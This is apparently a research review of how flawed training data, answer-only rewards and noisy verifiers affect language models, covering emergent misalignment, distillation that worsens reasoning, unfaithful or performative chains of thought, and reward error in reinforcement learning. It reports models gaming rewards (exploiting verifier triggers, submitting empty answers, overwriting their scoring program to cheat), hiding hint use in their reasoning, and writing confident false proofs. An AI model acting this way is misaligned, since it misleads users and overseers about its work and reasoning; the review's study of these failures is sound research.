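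Subtly wrong answers caused bad behaviour to spread slightly more than obviously wrong ones did. It also spread in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Some of the model's traces included references to taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". Bad behaviour can therefore spread in reasoning models, but this is not unique to them.

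In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in open models. After training on wrong career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 300 examples, was enough to produce a similar rate. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

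These experiments used almost nothing but bad advice, and the effect is much weaker in milder conditions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, at a rate of 18%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid much of the problem. With GPT-4o, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect with a few hundred harmless examples.

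*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on false facts can cause misalignment even when the facts are harmless, and cites similar findings for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Misalignment was greater when the model still disbelieved the false facts it had learned to state. The training also increased signs of overconfidence and dishonesty, which are more relevant to convincing errors than threats or criminal advice are.

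If the student's disbelief is what matters, honest mistakes should be less dangerous than deliberate falsehoods, because a student is less likely to recognise the mistakes as false. The incorrect traces in the study by Yu and colleagues were honest mistakes, since the teacher was trying to solve each problem. Asking their students the 44 questions could detect a change in character, which their benchmarks could not.

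## Can answers improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse?

Answers can improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse. In the clearest case, distillation made a small model better at choosing the right option in a medical exam, but the share of its reasoning steps that contained an error rose from about 31% to 50%. Rewards that depend only on the final answer also allow this to happen. The gap between answer quality and reasoning quality varies widely between models and seems to be shrinking in the best ones.

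### A model that answered better and explained worse

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Zhaoyang Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions to questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the solutions that reached the right answer. To compare the model before and after this training, they tested it on 1,273 new four-option questions.

The training worked by the usual measures. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% when it answered each question once, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when it answered 64 times and the most common answer counted. Calibration also improved, as the average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

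The researchers checked the reasoning by splitting one trace per question into steps. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, saw only the question, the answer key and a single step. They told it to ignore tone and confidence and label the step's factual content as correct, wrong or uncertain. Judging steps in isolation kept the judge from approving a false statement because the whole explanation sounded plausible. The step error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, excluding the roughly 9% of steps marked uncertain.

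The error rate rose because the traces contained more wrong steps and fewer correct ones. Wrong steps increased by about a third, from 3,117 to 4,113, even though the traces became shorter. Correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058.

Voting explains how answers could improve so much at the same time. The right option's average share of the 64 answers rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%, but a small shift can change which option wins. Of the 159 questions where the vote went from wrong to right, the right option had already been the runner-up in 123. A model can also choose the right letter when some of its statements about symptoms and mechanisms are false.

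The student can't simply have copied its teacher's mistakes, because the teacher's step error rate was only 17.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned how an expert explanation sounds without having the knowledge to fill it in correctly. They have not shown that this is the cause, but it fits their finding that the student used cautious words about as often after training as before. Readers therefore could not tell from its wording that its statements had become less reliable.

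### Why the change is more reliable than the rates

Jiang and colleagues do not claim that half of the student's steps were really false, because the rate depends heavily on who judges them.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Clinical expert | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

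A strict judge and a lenient one will disagree about how many steps are wrong, but each can detect a change because it applies the same standard to the student before and after training. All the judges found more errors after training.

The two smaller judges provide weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they declined to give a verdict on 61% to 76% of the student's steps. If every undecided step were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and a quarter of a point for Hunyuan, while Kimi's would still be 18.1 points.

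The clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. If divided evenly, that is only about 50 steps per model, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the 13-point rise. The review still matters because the expert ranked the three models in the same order as Kimi did and objected mostly to medical falsehoods, not to confident wording. The expert also found far fewer errors in the teacher's steps than Kimi did, which is another reason to distrust the absolute rates.

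Harder questions do not explain the rise in step errors. On the 784 questions where the student's trace ended in the right answer both before and after training, the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter that checks only final answers would have kept all of these traces.

The result also doesn't depend on the judge seeing the answer key. Without the key, Kimi's figures on 500 questions were 28.8% and 46.2%. The student had also changed its style, from numbered steps to smoother prose. When the researchers rewrote the traces to swap the two styles, the rates were 26.1% and 47.7%.

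One of the paper's more striking results was weaker when the judge, Kimi, could not see the answer key. With the key, Kimi's judgments put the error rate in steps proposing or weighing a diagnosis at 61.8%, up from 31.1%. Without it, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could have been chance. A judge that can see the answer may mark a reasonable suggestion as false because it points to a different diagnosis.

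### Where the effect stops

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and subjects. The accuracies in this table come from one answer per question.

| Test | Student | Answer accuracy | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
| Medical exam | Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Medical exam | Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
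| Medical exam | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Medical exam | Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Clinical cases | Qwen3-8B | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| School arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| School science | Qwen3-8B | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The damage was smaller in the larger Qwen students, perhaps because they had more of the knowledge the teacher's explanations required. Nobody has run the same audit on the much larger models most people use.

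Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved on both measures. It started with so little medical knowledge that imitating the teacher added some, along with the teacher's style. This result is less certain than the others because Mistral's traces were irregular and the judge gave no verdict on 15% of its steps after training.

In school science, the student already answered nearly every question correctly, and its short explanations were closely tied to its answers. The error rate showed no clear change. It fell slightly overall but rose by about one percentage point when each question counted equally.

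The arithmetic result is weaker evidence that the effect has limits. The researchers set it aside because the teacher's step error rate, 8.8%, was higher than the student's at the start, so the student was imitating worse reasoning than it could already produce. But the student still ended up with more errors than its teacher while its accuracy barely changed, so the effect was still present, though much smaller than in medicine.

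### Right answers to olympiad problems

Answer-only rewards also allow answers to improve while the reasoning gets worse, because they give equal credit to a proof and a lucky guess. When the task is to find a formula that holds for every whole number, a model can work out the first few cases, spot the pattern and earn the full reward without proving the formula.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found many solutions of this kind. It examined solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers, produced by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for right answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning with the official solutions available to them, and each verdict went through three rounds of review.

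| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (39.7%) |

Only about half of the right answers came with sound reasoning, and none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. The reviewers looked for guesses from a few cases, circular arguments, mishandled inequalities, and errors of calculation and logic.

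Of the sampled training solutions with right answers, probably 42.3% had flawed reasoning. The paper's text also gives the flawed share as 57.7%, but its table lists that figure as the share with sound reasoning. Even the lower figure would mean that filtering by answer let through a lot of bad reasoning.

Guo and colleagues did not examine the models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their results whether the rewards made the reasoning worse. Other evidence suggests that a large gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is not inevitable. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 former olympiad contestants and national finalists grade more than 5,000 proofs. On one set of problems, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave right answers about equally often. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, whereas Gemini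 lost only 8% of its accuracy when a correct proof was required.

These figures describe the models of 2025. The best model in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) earned about 25% of the marks for its proofs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 earned 95.24% on the 2026 Olympiad, with three leading models as graders. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models.

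Where the gap remains, it is hard to detect automatically. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four judges, most of them designed to score individual steps. They recognised 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed solutions when the final answer was also wrong, but only 41.6% to 67.8% when the answer was right. Missing steps were again the hardest fault to catch.

### What answer-only rewards do to the trace

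In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning traces before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks separately, mostly puzzles and exercises in logic or algorithms, and rewarded only the final answer.

The researchers' causal importance score measures how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer at each cut with the probability after the full trace. The score is the average difference across the cuts. A score near zero means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

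Their other measure, sufficiency, assesses whether the trace points clearly to an answer. They deleted the answer from the trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to supply it, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the two replies agree. The test is lenient and does not check whether the steps are true.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, traces shrank to a general plan without the intermediate grids. Accuracy can improve even when this happens.

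This probably happened because the model did not need written steps for these tasks. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a copy trained to answer immediately did about five points better than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, reasoning raised scores by 18 points. Answer-only rewards therefore seem to preserve useful steps only where the model needs them.

The experiment covered models with at most 7 billion parameters and no previous training as reasoning models. The faults were also fairly easy to correct, since adding either measure to the reward made traces more informative without lowering accuracy.

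### False, unfaithful and unreadable reasoning

The medical audit counted false statements, while the experiment with 40 tasks tested whether the trace affected the answer and whether another model could use it. A trace can have any of these three faults without the others, though researchers often treat them as one problem.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning trace faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. The steps must bear on the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, and the trace must not leave out an important cause. They add soundness as a fourth criterion but concede that it is not strictly necessary, because a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

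One of the paper's examples asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13, so the perimeter is 30. An adapted version shows how the faults differ:

| Fault | What happens | What a reader may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False step | The trace gives the longest side as 16, then adds 13 and reaches 30 | The length of the side |
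| Unfaithful trace | The model remembers that the answer is 30, then writes out a correct derivation | How the model got the answer |
| Unreadable trace | The trace jumps to 30 through fragments that nobody can follow | Perhaps nothing, but the reader can't check the answer |

A model's explanation can be entirely true and still be unfaithful, because it leaves out how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it partly relied on stored patterns, such as the approximate result of adding a number near 36 to one near 60. Asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the explanation doesn't mention the stored patterns.

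A trace can also omit an outside influence on the answer. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers planted an answer in the prompt as a hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint about 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%. Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

The medical audit shows that false steps can become more common without the reasoning becoming a justification for an answer already chosen. Jiang and colleagues measured the probability that the student assigned to its eventual answer before writing any reasoning. With training, that probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64 and the student settled on its answer later in the trace, yet its steps were more often false. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

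*GRACE* (2026) defines a step as "unfaithful" if it departs from a document the model was given. This is closer to a false step than to an unfaithful trace in the sense used here. By the paper's definition, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Some traces are performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it has already settled on. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through the trace. They also interrupted the model and made it answer. For comparison, they had another language model read the unfinished trace and report whether it had reached a conclusion.

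On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult graduate-level science questions, R1's internal predictions and its written reasoning improved at almost the same pace. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was also smaller on the hard questions, but it did not disappear. Stopping the models as soon as the classifiers were confident saved up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

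Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in R1 responses where the model's internal confidence shifted substantially. They are therefore probably signs of real uncertainty.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The answer often became fixed in a single step, well before the trace ended, and the researchers could shorten traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

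In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the written trace with a signal of internal commitment at every step, across nine models and seven benchmarks. The two matched on 61.9% of steps, and 58.0% of the mismatches came after the internal signal had stabilised. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy practically unchanged, which suggests that the models did not need them.

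The 61.9% is a rough estimate because the researchers treated a trace as having reached the correct answer as soon as the text mentioned it, even if the model was only considering it. The internal signal is the probability of the correct answer, so the method also reveals little about traces that lead to wrong ones.

### Which faults can mislead a reader

False steps in the reasoning are the most direct danger, and they can do harm even when the answer is right. A doctor who reads a correct diagnosis may remember a false statement in the explanation about a drug and apply it to another patient, and a student may learn an invalid proof.

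Performative and otherwise unfaithful traces mainly mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. A reader may think the model weighed the alternatives when it only wrote about them, or may miss that a hint in the prompt decided the answer. But if the reasons in the trace are sound, the reader still has good grounds to accept the answer.

A wrong answer in mathematics can't follow from true premises by valid steps, so even an unfaithful trace that leads to one must contain a falsehood, an invalid step or a gap that a careful reader could find. Readers have less protection in medicine, where a trace can list only true findings and still support the wrong diagnosis by leaving out the finding that rules it out.

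Automatic tests of faithfulness are least useful when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that these tests could not reliably distinguish an honest mistake from an unfaithful one when the answer was wrong, although they could partly separate faithful reasoning from after-the-fact justification when it was right.

Unreadable traces are less likely to persuade anyone. In the experiment with exam problems, participants rejected most wrong answers when they did not find the trace helpful. But nobody can use an unreadable trace to find an error.

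More accurate models may be somewhat harder to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) gave two much weaker models parts of 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how often those weaker models could then finish the problem. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh of the twelve for how much its traces helped, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. The study tested whether traces help small language models, so its results may not apply to human readers.

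Training can also make reasoning less readable. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a judge model rated reasoning traces 2.1 points less readable after training that rewarded only correct answers.

Readable writing helps people check sound reasoning, but it can also make a false argument more appealing. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared correct proofs for length and simplicity, and found these qualities only weakly related to a model's accuracy. The comparison had to exclude wrong proofs because models that failed to solve a problem often wrote elegant-looking proofs anyway, which would have raised the scores of weaker models. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and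 o3 wrote all but five of those.

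## How much error in the reward can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. Random errors mostly slow training, as long as the verifier is still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes become more convincing.

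### One wrong reward in a group of eight

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, three right and five wrong. Group relative policy optimisation compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. With correct rewards, the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong answer gets −0.77.

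Now suppose the verifier accepts one of the wrong answers. The mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5, so every accepted answer gets +1 and every rejected answer gets −1. The table also shows the case where the verifier instead rejects one of the right answers.

| | Correct rewards | One wrong answer accepted | One right answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, accepted | +1.29 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
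| Right answer, rejected | none | none | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | none | +1.00 | none |
| Wrong answers, rejected | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Average for right answers minus average for wrong ones | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.54 |

With a single error in the reward, training still makes right answers more likely relative to wrong ones on average, though by about a quarter less. But it also reinforces one wrong answer as strongly as each of the right ones.

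The damage is greater on a question the model can't yet solve. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that answer gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The largest advantage in the example therefore goes to a wrong answer, and the group has no right answer to offset it.

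### When errors reverse the direction of learning

The same comparison works for any verifier. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *r*, and a wrong answer earns it with probability *a*. The difference between their average rewards is

J = (1 − *r*) − *a* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

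Subtracting the group's mean leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales it. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is therefore J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example with one wrong acceptance, *a* is 1/5 and *r* is 0, so J is 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.60, as in the table.

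Statisticians call J Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used it to predict how training would go. If *p* is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplest model each step changes *p* in proportion to

−(J ÷ standard deviation) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness and the model drifts. If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. The formula also implies that a model learns little from questions it almost always or almost never gets right.

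The title refers to the most optimistic prediction, that as long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns (the rate) but not the accuracy it eventually reaches (the fate). Training with a verifier that has J = 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training with a perfect one.

Rad and colleagues tested how much reward error reinforcement learning can tolerate by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping verdicts on whether its solutions were correct. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

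| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The claim that the size of J affects only the speed of learning is less secure, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the paper's own analysis shows that J then affects final accuracy as well as speed.

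J alone does not explain two results. False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J of 0.3. Accuracy also collapsed at J = −0.1, although such a small negative value should have caused only a slow decline. The researchers suggest that the failing model may have written answers over the length limit, which the software scored as zero.

### Two verifiers, measured

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers on 500 answers to competition mathematics problems. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones (10.4% of the total). For example, it rejected the decimal 0.028672 because the answer key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A language model used as a verifier accepted 168 wrong answers (33.6% of the total) and rejected 81 right ones (16.2%).

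These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so subtracting them from 1 gives the verifiers' accuracies (0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the language model), not J. Calculating J requires dividing the false acceptances by the number of wrong answers and the false rejections by the number of right ones. The paper does not give the number of right answers, so the table assumes that half were right.

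| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0 of 250 (0%) | 52 of 250 (20.8%) | 0.79 |
| Language model | 168 of 250 (67.2%) | 81 of 250 (32.4%) | 0.00 |

The language model does poorly however many of the answers were right. Its J is at most 0.04, which it reaches if about 205 of them were right. The 33.6% that Gupta and Joshi list as its false positive rate therefore makes it look much stricter than it was.

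Cai and colleagues also trained four small models with each kind of reward. Rule-based rewards raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3 to 16 points. Rewards from a language-model judge raised it by 4 to 7 points for three models and lowered it by 4 for the fourth. Rule-based rewards did better for all four models, as expected from the rule-based program's higher J. But a verifier with a J of zero should not have helped, so either the judge did better on the training problems or the models improved for some other reason.

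Language models can be strict verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its J is about 0.59. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to reject.

### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

The evidence for tolerance comes largely from experiments with flipped rewards. In 2025, Lv and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. The formula predicts that the model should still learn, since J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn.

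Other models and settings tolerated less error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A third study found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, but its training omitted a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

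In a second line of evidence, Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on incorrect labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those labels and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

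They used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, then used a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to look for supposedly wrong labels that matched a valid answer. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 labels found no correct ones.

When trained on truly wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Performance fell by 1.5 points even when only 10% of labels were wrong, and the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, reaching 9.8 points at 100%.

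Zhu and Kang also found the effect with human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples (62%) and corrected them, with a second person checking each correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original data than on the corrected data. The test set had also been corrected, so errors in it cannot explain the gap.

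Their paper presents the earlier claims of robustness as invalid. That is fair for the experiment with wrong labels, but the experiment with flipped rewards involved a different kind of error. Reversing the reward on a question rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas a wrong label rewards only one, which in this dataset was an answer Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced. The model matched these labels easily, earning average rewards 149% higher than with correct labels.

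This also shows a limit of J. If a question's label is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and training only on such questions should make the model worse. Yet the trained model got more answers right on the first try, perhaps because it had learned the required format. When both models had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels instead, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

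### Why did random rewards seem to work?

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to its answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should have taught the model nothing.

The gain did not carry over to other model families. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems. They describe three competing explanations:

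- **A side effect of the training algorithm.** The algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours habits the model already has, and that Qwen has a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- **Contamination.** Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
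- **The strength of the model.** A third group calculated that the side effect is too small to teach anything. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that strong models can improve under random rewards without having seen the test.

These explanations can each be partly true, and the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Zhu and Kang found that a reward for format alone matched training on wrong labels, which, like the first explanation, suggests that training can bring out abilities a model already has.

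Results with random rewards therefore don't provide good evidence that verifiers are unimportant. They do show that higher accuracy on an old benchmark is a poor sign of a good reward. This affects the whole field, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy if training is short or a penalty holds the model near its starting point. If the verifier wrongly accepts answers with some recognisable feature, the model can learn to supply that feature, and accuracy may then plateau or collapse.

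The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program could check every answer exactly, so the researchers could deliberately add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

In one test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% with one trigger word and 0.6% with another. The models had adopted the style of answer in which the word normally appears, rather than simply inserting it into their usual answers. The first word belonged to a harmless opening, while the second belonged to a style in which the model pretended to run a calculation and made up the result.

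Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two answers in the group of eight contain the trigger. If one is right and the other wrong, the conditional advantage is (1.29 − 0.77) ÷ 2 = +0.26, and rewarding the trigger does limited damage. If both are wrong, it is −0.77, and rewarding the trigger teaches the model to answer badly.

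How often the trigger appears at the start also matters. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage could spread even if they were rare, because they appeared alongside correct answers. When they spread, accuracy levelled off too early.

A verifier that accepted near misses had a similar effect. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all answers in a group earned the same reward and the model had little to learn from. The researchers then tried a stricter verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

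The stricter verifier started with the higher J but led to the worse outcome. J describes the direction of learning at one moment, but the error rates change as the model adapts to the verifier. Rad and colleagues allowed for changing rates in their theory but held them fixed in their experiments.

False rejections were much less harmful. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, but fixing such errors raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

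Models also find triggers that nobody planted. In one study in the survey, a model trained against a judge that replied only yes or no. Five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. However, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is only a rough guide to how well it will work in training, because the model's answers change as it trains.

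### Weak tests that did little harm

A verifier can make the same mistakes every time without the model learning to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version adds about 105 tests per exercise.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in ten separate runs, each for 400 steps on the same 250 exercises. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the other five for passing the additional tests. Zhang then scored all ten trained models on new exercises, using the additional tests. Zhang had registered the main predictions in advance.

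The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with them were 0.20 points less accurate on new exercises. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, so any average harm was small. In Zhang's terms, the models selected errors they already made rather than learning to exploit the tests. Wrongly accepted programs were as common at the first training step as later, and untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Each weak set of tests lets through different mistakes, so the models may have had no single trick to learn.

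The two sets of tests also gave different results for reasons other than bugs in the programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had accepted and the additional tests rejected. Of these, 47.6% were actually wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest reflected quirks of the tests. In two other model families, the shares that were wrong were 45.4% and 62.8%.

This is reassuring about small models and short exercises, but a larger model working on a long programming task has more ways to satisfy a test without solving the problem, and may have more time to find them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the program that scored them. In one, the model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

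### Correcting for a verifier's mistakes

If a verifier's error rates are known, developers can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. The first, backward correction, replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *r*)

Suppose the false acceptance rate is 10% and the false rejection rate is 20%, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected answer gets −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would have given.

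The method has two weaknesses. Dividing by J magnifies random fluctuations as J approaches zero. The correction also has no effect if the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, because those steps undo any uniform shift or rescaling. Developers therefore have to use the correction in place of the usual normalisation.

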